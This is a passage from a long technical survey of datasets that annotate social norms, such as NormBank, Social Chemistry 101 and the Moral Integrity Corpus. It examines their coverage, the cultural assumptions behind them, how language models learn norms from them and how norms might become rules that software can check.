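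Ziems and colleagues conclude that, 94% of the time, the taxonomy captures the kinds of constraints annotators were looking for. This is weak evidence of coverage, because the annotators had learned from the taxonomy what to look for. Their instructions explained 24 example constraints, their qualifying test included questions about the taxonomy, and they had the menus in front of them as they worked. Choosing from a menu was also the quickest way to earn the bonus for each constraint. Annotators' feedback had already led Ziems and colleagues to add a group of conditions, so the taxonomy had partly been fitted to the people who then tested it.

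One of the paper's experiments gives a rough idea of how much the menus mattered. Ziems and colleagues had two versions of GPT-3 write constraints after seeing seven examples but no menus. About 85% of the models' constraints fitted the taxonomy, but only 33% used a listed value. Part of the gap between the two figures must come from wording, since "kid" doesn't match "child", and GPT-3 was a poor substitute for a person. Still, people writing without menus would also choose their own words and have no reason to stay within SCENE's categories.

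The 94% also seems to include some poor fits. In the record about watching a sunset, a worker entered the park's early closing time under "condition or state", a field meant for a person's temporary states. The constraint presumably counts as fitting because the worker put it in an existing field.

More importantly, the percentage leaves out conditions that workers couldn't enter. Ziems and colleagues concede that constraints can't reasonably capture every situation and that some roles and behaviours are hard to describe briefly. They leave defining which situations are out of scope to later work, and they don't report how often workers gave up or settled for something simpler. If a worker thought a practical joke was okay "if they're the sort of friends who would laugh" but entered "OTHER's role is friend", the entry would look like a perfect fit in the statistics.

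In a fairer test, people would write down conditions without seeing the form, others would try to fit those conditions into it, and a third group would judge what was lost. Rao and colleagues' hand-sorted contexts come closest to this, but a language model wrote them.

### A thousand times more combinations than norms

SCENE lists 404 environmental constraints and 578 attribute constraints, or 982 in total. The average norm has 2.63 constraints, so groups of three are a reasonable size to consider. The number of ways to choose three is:

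982 × 981 × 980 / 6 = 157,345,860

A single behaviour in a single setting has about 157 million possible triples, roughly a thousand times the 155,423 norms in all of NormBank. NormBank has about 113 behaviours in each of 129 settings, or around 14,500 pairs of behaviour and setting. If workers covered every pair, each has about 11 norms on average.

The 157 million is an upper limit for these two menus, because many triples are impossible. The environment menu includes 195 countries, for example, and a restaurant can't be in both Peru and Japan. But leaving out every triple with more than one country reduces the total only to about 141 million. The calculation omits roles, other people's behaviour and typed values. Allowing "is not" as well as "is" would turn each triple into eight.

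These numbers understate NormBank's coverage, because most conditions make no difference to most behaviours. For example, the time of day matters when a cook runs a blender, but the cook's hair colour doesn't. If only five conditions matter for a behaviour, there are 25 ways to combine one, two or three of them. If ten matter, there are 175. Many of these combinations would have the same verdict as a more general norm, so a few well-chosen records could cover most of them. It is hard to know which combinations are exceptions, like the waiter's soda. Ziems and colleagues accept that nobody could list every combination and propose using language models to extend the collection.

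### Countries the annotators did not live in

NormBank's annotators all lived in the United States, but its country menu let them record what is normal in any of 194 other countries. The record doesn't show whether the annotator grew up in that country, once visited it or was guessing. This can work, as it did with the annotator who knew about Cambodian New Year, but it can also go wrong, as in the test question where Hinduism simply rules out shrimp.

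*Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) sorts NormBank's records by the country they mention and puts the North American share at almost 30%. That figure presumably counts only records that name a country, because only 24% of all the norms mention any identity attribute, including country. If so, about 70% of the records that name a country describe places outside North America, which makes the missing information about who wrote them a serious problem.

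*Social Chemistry 101* has a narrower scope, the English-speaking cultures of North America. Forbes and colleagues give kissing someone on the cheek as an example of a greeting whose acceptability varies widely elsewhere. But the schema has no country field, so a rule about greetings reads as if it applied everywhere. Someone who combined the dataset with a French one would have to add the culture to every rule.

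Norms also change over time. Ziems and colleagues have no data on how quickly NormBank's norms will become unreliable. They suggest repeating the data collection in other regions and in future decades.

### Relationships, repairs and pictures

Later schemas cover norms that the founding datasets handle badly. Pham and colleagues describe each situation by ten social factors, which they call a frame. Five are the conversation's culture, location, topic, formality and type of norm, such as apology or request. The other five are the speakers' ages, genders, social relation, social distance and relative power. The last three apply to the pair of speakers, whereas a NormBank constraint describes one person at a time. A frame can record that a student is criticising a professor and that the professor has more power.

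ChatGPT then wrote 155,929 norms for 28,804 frames in six cultures. That is almost exactly the size of NormBank, without the cost of human annotators. But the values listed for the ten factors allow about 63 million combinations, so the frames cover roughly one in 2,200. Pham and colleagues removed frames that seemed unrealistic, such as a student and a professor chatting about everyday trivialities in a police station, whereas NormBank's workers were told to look for unusual circumstances.

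The frames also leave out much of ordinary life. All five types of norm are about talking, so running a blender at 5am can appear only as something to apologise for. The ten topics include counter-terrorism and police corruption but not health, because Pham and colleagues took many of their values from earlier datasets. Every norm is a recommendation, so a taboo can be recorded only as advice to avoid it.

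Filling in a frame doesn't guarantee that the norm will reflect its contents. Pham and colleagues found that ChatGPT often failed to use all the factors and wrote norms that were too general. Recording the speakers' ages adds nothing if the norm is just "be polite". British norms were the most numerous, at 34,213, and British raters gave them the lowest score for correctness, 3.16 out of 5, compared with the 4.01 that American raters gave American norms. That could reflect weaker norms or a harsher rater. The paper mentions five raters for each norm in one place and a single annotator for each culture in another.

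*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) adds the order of events to the record by annotating whole conversations. It contains 10,800 of them, in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third the speakers follow a norm, in another third someone breaks it, and in the rest someone breaks it and then repairs the damage, for example by apologising. Each turn has labels for whether it follows the norm and for what the speaker intends and feels. A NormBank record has no sequence of turns, so it could not show that a joke came too soon after an insult.

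The conversations draw on 120 specific norms per language, ten in each of 12 categories such as condolence and thanks. The dataset therefore covers a narrow range of norms but treats each in depth, with about 30 conversations per norm. It also has parameters for honorifics, the Korean forms that show respect, which a designer working only in English might not have thought to include.

It covers three languages, but its treatment of culture is limited. Hong and colleagues note that its "English" norms are mostly American. They had a language model derive the Korean norms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, then adapted norms from an earlier English and Chinese dataset to match them. This makes the three lists easy to compare, but a Chinese norm with no Korean counterpart is less likely to appear.

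Yerukola and colleagues turned norms from 16 countries into 3,272 pairs of images. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four koi or three. Four would offend because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while three has no special meaning. Annotators from each country labelled every image as culturally appropriate, inappropriate or neutral. The "neutral" label separates behaviour that a norm approves from behaviour that no norm covers. The labels "okay" and "expected/OK" in the founding datasets tend to blur this distinction.

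Yerukola and colleagues filtered out norms that a picture can't show, such as "remain humble" and rules about forms of address. They also dropped a norm that the bride's family should give a Japanese tea set, because the picture wouldn't show whose family was giving it. Of the annotations on the remaining images, only 38.6% passed checks on whether the image matched its description and whether annotators agreed. Vietnam has 410 pairs and the United States has 92. Yerukola and colleagues attribute this difference partly to their source benchmarks and partly to culture, based on a theory that some cultures express more through gesture and setting than through words. The two explanations are hard to separate without a count of each country's norms.

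| Dataset | Cultures | Where the norms came from | What the fields add | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 6 | ChatGPT | The relationship between two speakers | Anything but talk |
| Hong and colleagues | 3 | A language model, a values survey and an earlier dataset | Repair after a breach | Anything but talk |
| Yerukola and colleagues | 16 | Three earlier benchmarks | A visible contrast | Anything a picture can't show |

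Adding up the sizes of such datasets would overstate their coverage, because many reuse the same norms. NormAd, a benchmark of etiquette from 75 countries, is one of Yerukola and colleagues' three sources. It also supplies 725 of the 1,636 norms in *CRISP* (2026), which puts each norm in up to three different times, places and social settings. *Whose Norms?* (2026) draws on NormAd and a second source that covers 149 countries. Each of its scenarios has 48 versions, which combine 16 pairings of age and gender with three relations between the two people's countries, so its 318,720 items come from 6,640 scenarios. The extra versions can show whether a model's answer changes with the people involved, but they add no new norms.

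### Rules that exist only in one group

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that no static collection could keep up with norms. They say norms are extremely numerous because a community classifies almost every act, including reading particular books, as acceptable or not. Norms also change quickly and vary from group to group. Many are arbitrary, like dress codes and greeting rituals, and a group can sustain almost any rule by punishing those who break it. A newcomer therefore has to work out the rules from how the group behaves. Wynn and colleagues name Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories among the work that treats norms as stable.

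To test whether language models can do this, the experiment used 48 invented, pointless norms, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer, played by a small language model, joined two other models to discuss difficult exam questions. If its message followed the hidden norm, the others shared their reasoning; otherwise, they replied "No response."

A memory of its last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when a much stronger model played that role. It did much better with a separate component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's own to match. But these components also copied habits that the group didn't enforce. In one case the real norm was to include a certain symbol, and the component inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". When Wynn and colleagues limited messages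 to 200 words and gave group members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet, the newcomers kept copying those habits and followed the real norm less often.

The results for realistic norms are better. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote group chats with an unstated local norm. In one, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, so a general rule about comforting friends would mislead a newcomer. Eight models followed the local norm in an average of 33% of scenarios when asked only to reply. When a prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern might matter, the average rose to 46%, and Claude Fable 5 went from 47% to 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84%, though Gemini models had also screened the scenarios and judged the replies. The test has only 38 scenarios, all chosen because the group demonstrates its norm clearly, so it doesn't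 include the distracting habits that misled Wynn and colleagues' newcomers.

Wynn and colleagues' argument is convincing for local rules, since no dataset will contain the rule that nobody in a particular flat uses the blue mug. The argument is weaker for norms that most groups share and that change slowly, such as the norm against hitting people. A static record also has some advantages even for local rules.

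A schema can help by suggesting what to look for. In Winiarek and colleagues' test, a single hint that a norm might exist helped some models a great deal. SCENE's menus provide a longer list of such hints. A newcomer who sees someone get a cold stare for drinking coffee could use them to check that person's role, the time and who else was present.

A record could also help separate rules from habits. NormBank's labels mix the two, but the pressure field in Social Chemistry 101 would help somewhat.

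The advantage is greatest for serious norms that people rarely break. Someone could work in a hospital for years without seeing a colleague punished for reading a neighbour's medical file. A newcomer would learn little about that rule from watching the staff, and would have to break it to learn it by trial and error.

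## What language models learn from annotated norms

Language models train on sequences of text, so the founding projects had to turn a record's fields into a sequence, which they did in different ways. Their models date from 2018 to 2022 and are now obsolete, but the results help show which fields a model could learn from and whether any test required it to combine norms.

### Turning fields into text

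*Social Chemistry 101* gives every attribute value its own token, a unit of text that the model handles like a single word. There is one token for "bad" and another for "against", and further tokens announce whether attributes, a rule or an action comes next. With ordinary words in place of the tokens, a training sequence for the noise rule might read:

Situation: my roommate ran the blender at 5am. Attributes: social norm, 75–90% agree. Rule: it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping.

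A new token means nothing to a model until training adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Forbes and colleagues gave the model a head start by copying the embedding of the matching English word. For values with two words, they took the average:

embedding(morality/ethics) = [embedding(morality) + embedding(ethics)] / 2

The value "bad" therefore started with everything the model had learned about the word "bad" from ordinary text, including phrases such as "bad weather".

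To define what the models should learn, Forbes and colleagues split the probability of a whole record into two factors. Here s is the situation, r the rule and a the action. The attributes, b, consist of those that describe the rule (b_r) and those that describe the action (b_a):

p(r, a, b | s) = p(a, b_a | r, b_r, s) × p(r, b_r | s)

The last factor is the probability of a rule and its attributes given the situation, and the factor before it is the probability of an action and its attributes given the rule. The equation holds for any data because it follows from the definition of conditional probability.

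Forbes and colleagues thought the action was too easy to predict from the rule, which usually contains it. They replaced that factor with p(a, b_a | s), so one model generated rules and another generated actions without the rule as input. For the blender, the first might produce a rule about noise and the second an action such as apologising to a roommate.

Forbes and colleagues trained each model on five tasks at once, which they created by leaving out different fields. The model for rules, for example, learned to write a rule, predict attributes, write a rule that fits given attributes, label an existing rule, and choose attributes and then write a matching rule.

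For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues put the setting first, then the behaviour, the norm label and the constraints, with a token for AND between constraints:

Setting: apartment. Behaviour: run a blender. Label: unexpected. Constraints: time of day is early morning AND OTHER's behaviour is sleeping.

The format has no token for OR. Because the label comes before the constraints, the model can take a setting, a behaviour and a label and generate suitable constraints, as the annotators did. Ziems and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the label from the constraints.

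A sequence has an order, which a conjunction does not. In logic, "it is early AND a housemate is asleep" means the same as "a housemate is asleep AND it is early". A language model of this kind predicts each token from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The model can therefore give the two versions different probabilities. AND follows a fixed rule in a formula, but here it is a token whose effect the model has to learn from examples.

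In the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues kept the annotation fields out of the generated text. One set of models wrote a rule from the question and the reply, and separate classifiers labelled the rules afterwards. Users couldn't request a rule with a severity of 5, but they could generate many rules and keep those the classifier graded as severe.

### Which attributes the models followed

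To test the Social Chemistry 101 models, Forbes and colleagues had people judge whether the generated rules and actions had the right attributes. They scored these judgments with F1, which equals the share of matches when a field has a single value. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91, but the 0.91 comes from an easier test in which the model chose its own attributes. When the researchers supplied the attributes, GPT-2 XL followed them most consistently, with scores from 0.28 to 0.90. The table compares these scores with those of rules and actions drawn at random from the dataset.

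| Field | Random draw | GPT-2 XL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule category | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Moral foundations | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.41 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Agency | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with the judgment | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
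| Taking action | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On legality, GPT-2 XL did no better than a random draw, even though 0.74 looks like a good score. The likely reason is that most everyday actions are legal. Suppose that 85% of the requests are for a legal action and that 85% of randomly drawn actions are legal. If illegal and tolerated acts count as one group, the two will match by chance this often:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.74

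Under the same assumptions, a program that wrote only about legal actions would score 0.85 without any knowledge of the law. Agency has a similar problem, because most rules are about what people do rather than what happens to them.

The differences in the last column are more informative than the scores. GPT-2 XL learned most about social judgment, cultural pressure and taking action. A random action has nothing to do with the situation, so choosing at random scored only 0.01 for taking action. GPT-2 XL improved on this with 0.28, but it still got this field wrong in most cases.

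A user who requests several attributes needs all of them to hold at once, and these scores don't measure that. If success on each of the six action fields were independent of success on the others, all six would be right about 1.5% of the time:

0.90 × 0.51 × 0.38 × 0.42 × 0.74 × 0.28 ≈ 0.015

The real figure is probably higher, because judgment and pressure tend to be correlated. Forbes and colleagues conclude that following a complete set of attributes remained difficult.

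Two further versions of GPT-2 XL help separate the effect of the dataset from that of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. One version had no pretraining and learned only from Social Chemistry 101. Raters gave its rules 1.35 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3, barely more than the 1.20 for random rules and well below the full model's 2.65. The other version was pretrained but never trained on the dataset. An automatic classifier gave its rules an F1 of 0.20 for attributes, compared with 0.53 for the full model and 0.42 for the version without pretraining.

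The model therefore seems to have learned from the annotations mainly what a rule looks like and which wordings go with labels such as "bad". Its ability to match rules to situations depended heavily on general text.

### Rules for chatbot replies

The best model for the Moral Integrity Corpus was a version of T5. Raters gave its rules an average of 4.02 out of 5 for relevance, almost the same as the 4.03 for rules written by people. Ziems and colleagues also report that nearly 28% of its rules were irrelevant, which they define as scoring below 2.

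These figures are hard to reconcile. Three raters scored each rule, so the highest possible average below 2 is 1.67. Even if every other rule had a perfect score, the overall average would be only slightly above the reported one:

0.28 × 1.67 + 0.72 × 5 ≈ 4.07

The 28% may belong to one of the two T5 versions that chose words by a different method, since their averages were 3.57 and 3.71.

BART, another model of the time, wrote the most fluent rules, but they were about as relevant as rules drawn at random (2.35 and 2.37).

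Ziems and colleagues also trained GPT-2 only on Social Chemistry 101 and had it write rules for these conversations. It did not outperform the models trained on the corpus, which they take as evidence that conversations pose distinct problems. But its rules scored 3.68 for relevance, about the same as the 3.66 for GPT-2 trained on the corpus and using what seems to be the same decoding method, so the older dataset's norms seem to have transferred fairly well to conversation. Its outputs were more than three times as long, though, and only 64% of them explained good and bad behaviour with a single judgment and action, compared with 87% for the GPT-2 trained on the corpus.

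### Conditions and verdicts in NormBank

The best NormBank classifier, RoBERTa, predicted whether a behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected under given conditions with 75.4% accuracy and an F1 of 72.1. Ziems and colleagues call classification a reliable method for expanding NormBank, but at that accuracy about one in four new labels would be wrong.

Generating the conditions was harder. Raters judged the label correct for 46% of the situations generated by BART, the best of the models trained on NormBank. The figure was 61.1% for the better version of GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, 55% for the human-written records, and 22% for the weakest version of T5.

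The gap of nine percentage points between BART and the annotators may be due to chance, because raters may have judged only 50 situations per model. The paper mentions 300, but every score for the trained models on this question is an even whole number, as it would be with 50.

BART's constraints never contradicted each other in this sample, whereas 17.5% of the human situations contained contradictions. However, BART used an average of 1.62 constraints, compared with 2.68 for the annotators, and a shorter list is less likely to contain a contradiction.

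In an example from Ziems and colleagues, GPT-3 and BART generated conditions under which drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected. GPT-3's conditions were that the weather is warm, the person is not the coach, and the person's behaviour is not "hydrate". BART's were that the person is an athlete and is playing sports. Both outputs fit the format of constraints joined by AND, but only BART's gives a sensible reason not to drink milk.

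Ziems and colleagues then tested whether training RoBERTa on NormBank first would help it with other tasks. For comparison, they trained it first on SocialIQa instead, a set of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions.

| Task | No extra training | SocialIQa first | NormBank first | Gain from NormBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging anecdotes | 68.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 0.4 points |
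| Choosing between two options in a dilemma | 64.3% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 6.8 points |
| SocialIQa | 59.9% | – | 64.2% | 4.3 points |
| CosmosQA (everyday cause and effect) | 59.8% | 63.5% | 61.2% | 1.4 points |

Practice with social questions in general probably accounts for most of the 6.8-point gain on dilemmas, since SocialIQa produced almost the same gain without norm labels or constraints. The gain is therefore weak evidence for the value of structured norms.

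### New situations and new combinations

Each project held out part of its data from training to use for testing, and the conclusions supported by its scores depend on which part it held out.

| Dataset | What the test data has that training lacks | What may appear in both |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | New situations | Rules with the same wording; the same sets of attribute values |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | New pairs of question and reply | The same question with another chatbot's reply |
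| NormBank | New pairs of setting and behaviour | The same behaviour in another setting; the same constraints |

All three tests require some generalisation. In NormBank, for example, a model might learn from many behaviours that being a child makes an act less acceptable in a bar, and apply this to a behaviour it hasn't seen in that setting. This is a form of the reuse test, since the constraint has to have the same effect in a new norm.

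None of the tests isolates the ability to combine conditions. Such a test would train a model on conditions separately and then test it on their combination. For example, the model could train on the norms that people at work may drink soda and that waiters may drink soda, then judge whether a waiter at work may. NormBank's split rules this out within a single setting, because all the records about a behavior in that setting, such as drinking soda in a restaurant, go either to training or to testing.

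The attribute test in Social Chemistry 101 has a similar limit. Forbes and colleagues took each set of requested attributes from an annotation of the same situation to avoid asking for anything impossible, so the test contains only combinations that an annotator had already chosen. They didn't deliberately test rare but possible combinations, such as illegal and very good, which might describe hiding a refugee from a government that persecutes her.

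### Delphi and compound situations

Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments, learned from Social Chemistry 101 and other datasets. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that Delphi's training set, Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgments. This set is separate from the later NormBank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the project's journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

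Because the whole situation goes in as one sentence, a user can add conditions freely. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports three related judgments:

| Situation | Delphi's judgment |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a phone call from my boss | Bad |
| The same, during workdays | Bad |
| The same, if I'm in a meeting | Justifiable |

Here Delphi changed its verdict for the meeting but not for the workday, as most people would, and it did so without a separate field for the condition. But each sentence adds only one condition, and a meeting is a very common excuse for missing a call, so the training data may well have contained something similar. The waiter's soda would be a harder test because neither condition alone changes the verdict.

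Delphi did worse on acts that may be illegal. In Jiang and colleagues' example, being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. But haste excuses many smaller faults, such as not stopping to chat with a neighbour, so a model has to learn that the same condition can excuse one act but not another.

A rule that no condition can excuse an illegal act would correct this mistake but cause others. Discover Magazine mentions running a red light in an emergency and stealing money to feed one's hungry children, which many people might excuse. Social Chemistry 101's legality field would mark both acts as illegal, but it cannot show that an emergency is a better excuse than being late.

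### Inferences with "must" and "may"

More recent studies test general-purpose models without special training on norm datasets. Ozeki and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on inferences about obligation and permission, and on syllogisms like the one about Mia and the first-year students. GPT-4o did best overall, getting 84.2% of the inferences right without examples and 97.0% when given one solved example of each pattern. On the syllogisms, examples raised its score from 78.3% to 92.3%.

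Some simple patterns were much harder than these averages suggest. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on four of them.

| Inference | Expected answer | No examples | With examples | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is obligatory, so it is permitted | Follows | 56.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| It is not permitted, so it is not obligatory | Follows | 100% | 100% | 78.3% |
| It is not permitted, so it is obligatory not to do it | Follows | 71.7% | 90.0% | 31.7% |
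| You must do A, so you must do A or B | Does not follow | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would accept both or neither. Unless it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o always accepted the second but often rejected the first.

Part of the problem is the wording. For example, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, and many people would agree. The same difference separates NormBank's "okay" from the logician's "permitted". However, "can choose to" is one of five phrases that Ozeki and colleagues used for permission. If all five were equally common, this one could explain at most 20 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-4o lost.

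The third inference only restates the definition of "forbidden", so a program can make it with a single substitution. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it accepted this inference less than a third of the time, so here the extra reasoning introduced mistakes.

The fourth inference is the puzzle about posting a letter or burning it, where Ozeki and colleagues follow ordinary intuition rather than standard deontic logic. One of their solved examples used the same letter, so GPT-4o's perfect score with examples shows that it could pick up which answer they wanted.

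GPT-4o relied on the content of an argument as well as its form. For syllogisms that conclude "A is not B" from "all B must C" and "A is not required to C", it was right in 90% of cases with sensible content but only 25% with invented words. With solved examples, its accuracy with invented words rose to 80%.

The other models did worse overall, but the two Llama models have identical syllogism scores in every column of the summary table, probably because of a copying error. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger at formal reasoning than GPT-4o, so the scores reflect what models could do in 2024.

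### Finding a norm and applying it

If someone in a kitchen asks a robot for a mug, and one is clean while two hold old coffee, the robot should probably bring the clean one. If the person is washing up, it should bring a dirty one. The request doesn't mention either norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a test built from 9,000 scenes like this. It covers seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first.

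Abrams and colleagues tested 12 models in three ways. The models first received only a description in English. Then they also received a formal record of the scene, with separate entries for the setting, the task and each object's properties. In the third test, they received a list of the norms to follow as well. The averages below are based on the scores of all 12 models.

| Model | Description | Description and formal record | Description, formal record and norms |
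|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes when it was given the norms, so its difficulty was in identifying which norm the scene called for rather than in applying it. A written collection of norms could help with this, provided that a person or a system selects the relevant entries.

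Abrams and colleagues conclude that models struggle when norms are implicit or in conflict, but their own study of people suggests a milder conclusion about implicit norms. Participants chose only the expected object in 31% to 65% of responses, depending on the norm, with an average of about 48% across the nine categories. GPT-4.1 scored 57%. The comparison is rough, because participants could choose several objects and often included the expected one among them. But when people disagree about which mug to bring, a score well below 100% doesn't prove that a model lacks social knowledge.

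The resolutions of the conflicts are even less certain. Participants chose only the expected object in 37% of responses for one conflict and 31% for the other, and their agreement was no better than chance. Abrams and colleagues kept only scenes in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for first place, so the "correct" resolution often had a plurality but not a majority.

GPT-4.1 handled the conflicts well once it had the list. Its 99.6% accuracy leaves 36 errors in 9,000 scenes, so even if all 36 were among the 2,000 conflict scenes, it would have got 98.2% of those right. But Abrams and colleagues write each conflict as a norm that already states the priority, such as "prioritize cleaning up hazards over dirty items". If the list included these statements, GPT-4.1 was applying a judgment someone had already written about how the norms combine. That would be like reading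 NormBank's third soda norm, which covers waiters at work, instead of deriving it from the other two.

### Passing norms along as prose

NORMCRAFT makes finding the norm a separate step. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model, the norm generator, to read a question and write up to three relevant norms as ordinary sentences. A second model, the responder, receives the question and these norms and writes the answer:

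norms = generator(question)

answer = responder(question, norms)

For instance, when someone asks for advice about sunscreen, the generator may add a local expectation about modest clothing, which the responder can include in its advice. Conditions such as "when visiting a temple" stay in the sentence.

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of cultural queries. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching a reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match a reference norm, averaged over all answers. The responder was always Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, and the generators in the last three rows were versions of the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

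| What the responder received | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Three stored norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| The question only, after training the responder itself | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Norms from an untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from an untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

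Coverage rose by 18 points compared with training the responder itself. An untrained generator raised coverage from 52.4% with the question alone to 72.7%, and NORMCRAFT's special training added another 4.1 points. An untrained generator as small as the responder reached 75.4%, so the generator's larger size was not essential. Having a model write down the relevant norms before answering seems to have been the most useful step, while training did more for faithfulness.

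Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. The untrained generator, given three examples, scored slightly higher than the trained one on coverage (75% against 73%) and faithfulness (47.6% against 45.8%), but both differences are well within the range of chance. The trained generator scored 18 points higher on coverage than the trained responder (95% interval 7 to 30 points), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

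Stored norms found by keyword search did slightly more harm than good on SafeWorld. On CultureBank, a benchmark based on online descriptions of cultural practices, they cut coverage from 81.3% to 45.3%. Sentences can share many words with a question and still be about the wrong country or occasion. A country field might have filtered some of them out, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

The measures also barely test whether the responder takes a norm's conditions into account. An answer needs only one matching claim to count towards coverage, so advice to cover one's shoulders everywhere might match a norm that applies only in temples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no explicit way to resolve conflicts between norms, so if two of the generator's sentences disagree, the responder has to choose between them.

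### Fields against prose

None of these studies compares fields with prose that has the same content. Abrams and colleagues come closest, but their formal record describes the scene, not the norm, and they supplied it alongside the English description, not in place of it. With the record, Granite-3 2B, a small IBM model, improved by 19 points, Llama-3 3B dropped by 22, and the average barely changed. In Social Chemistry 101, supplying the attributes slightly raised the relevance of GPT-2 XL's rules, from 2.53 to 2.65 out of 3, but those attributes gave the model extra information from an annotator who had read the situation.

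To test this directly, researchers could rewrite each of a set of NormBank records as a sentence, such as "In an apartment, it is unexpected to run a blender early in the morning while someone else is sleeping." They would give the records to one group of models and the sentences to another. Both groups would then judge combinations of conditions that neither had seen, including some, like the waiter's soda, where combining the conditions reverses the verdicts on each one alone.

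Current models can read either format easily, so any difference might be small when a model is given a single norm. Fields seem more likely to help when a program has to search thousands of norms for the few that apply, as keyword search results suggest.

Giving both formats exactly the same content would be difficult, though. For example, if a record mentions a roommate and someone sleeping, NormBank's constraints don't specify whether they are the same person, but whoever writes the sentence has to decide. If the models given sentences then did better, the reason might be the information the writer added.

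## From annotated norms to rules that software can check

Someone who hears that "talking loudly in a library is unexpected for a visitor" can follow the norm straight away. A program that monitors a reading room can't, even if the norm arrives as a tidy record in NormBank's format:

Setting: library. Behaviour: talk loudly. Label: unexpected. Constraint: PERSON's role is "visitor".

Before the program can use this record, a programmer has to connect the words to data, decide what happens when data is missing, choose what "unexpected" means in practice, and add the exceptions.

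### Connecting words to data

A library's equipment might record a room number, a badge scan and a sound level of 68 decibels, but not that a visitor is talking loudly. Alcaraz describes three ways of turning such raw data into facts that a rule can use. The simplest is a hand-written test. In the thesis's example, a self-driving taxi is "speeding" if its speed is at or above the limit, so driving at exactly the limit counts as speeding. A function can also compute facts, such as how many cars are nearby. Finally, another AI system can extract facts from pictures, sounds or text, although this takes more computing power and is harder to set up.

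For the library, a programmer might decide that anything above 65 decibels is loud. The record contains no such number, and whoever wrote it probably didn't have one in mind. A dropped book would also cross the threshold. An audio model could tell speech from a falling book, but then the rule depends on what the model classifies as loud, which an engineer can't look up.

The role is easier to measure but needs a definition. If the badge system lists people as "member", "guest" or "staff", the program needs a definition of which ones count as visitors. Logicians call a statement that one thing counts as another a "constitutive norm". In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. The library might decide that a librarian counts as a visitor on her day off. NormBank has no field for such definitions. Its links to the ConceptNet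 database might connect "visitor" to "guest", but they are unlikely to cover a librarian on her day off.

Olson and colleagues have the same problem when their system has to recognise that mentioning a prescription is a way of sharing medical records. They give it a large store of general knowledge, which they assume contains whatever the system needs.

### Missing and conflicting facts

Suppose the badge scan fails, so the program can't determine whether the person talking is a visitor. Gupta and colleagues handle such gaps with answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. ASP has two kinds of negation. The expression "not visitor" holds when the program can't prove the person is a visitor, while "-visitor" holds only when it can prove she isn't. A fact can therefore be true, false or unknown.

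The programmer still has to choose what an unknown role means for the ban:

| Condition in the rule | What happens after a failed scan |
|---|---|
| visitor (the program can prove that she is one) | The ban doesn't apply, even to a visitor |
| not -visitor (the program can't prove that she isn't one) | The ban applies, even to a librarian |

The record gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't mention emergencies, perhaps because the annotator considered them irrelevant or didn't think of them. If the programmer treats an unmentioned condition as irrelevant, the ban still applies during a fire.

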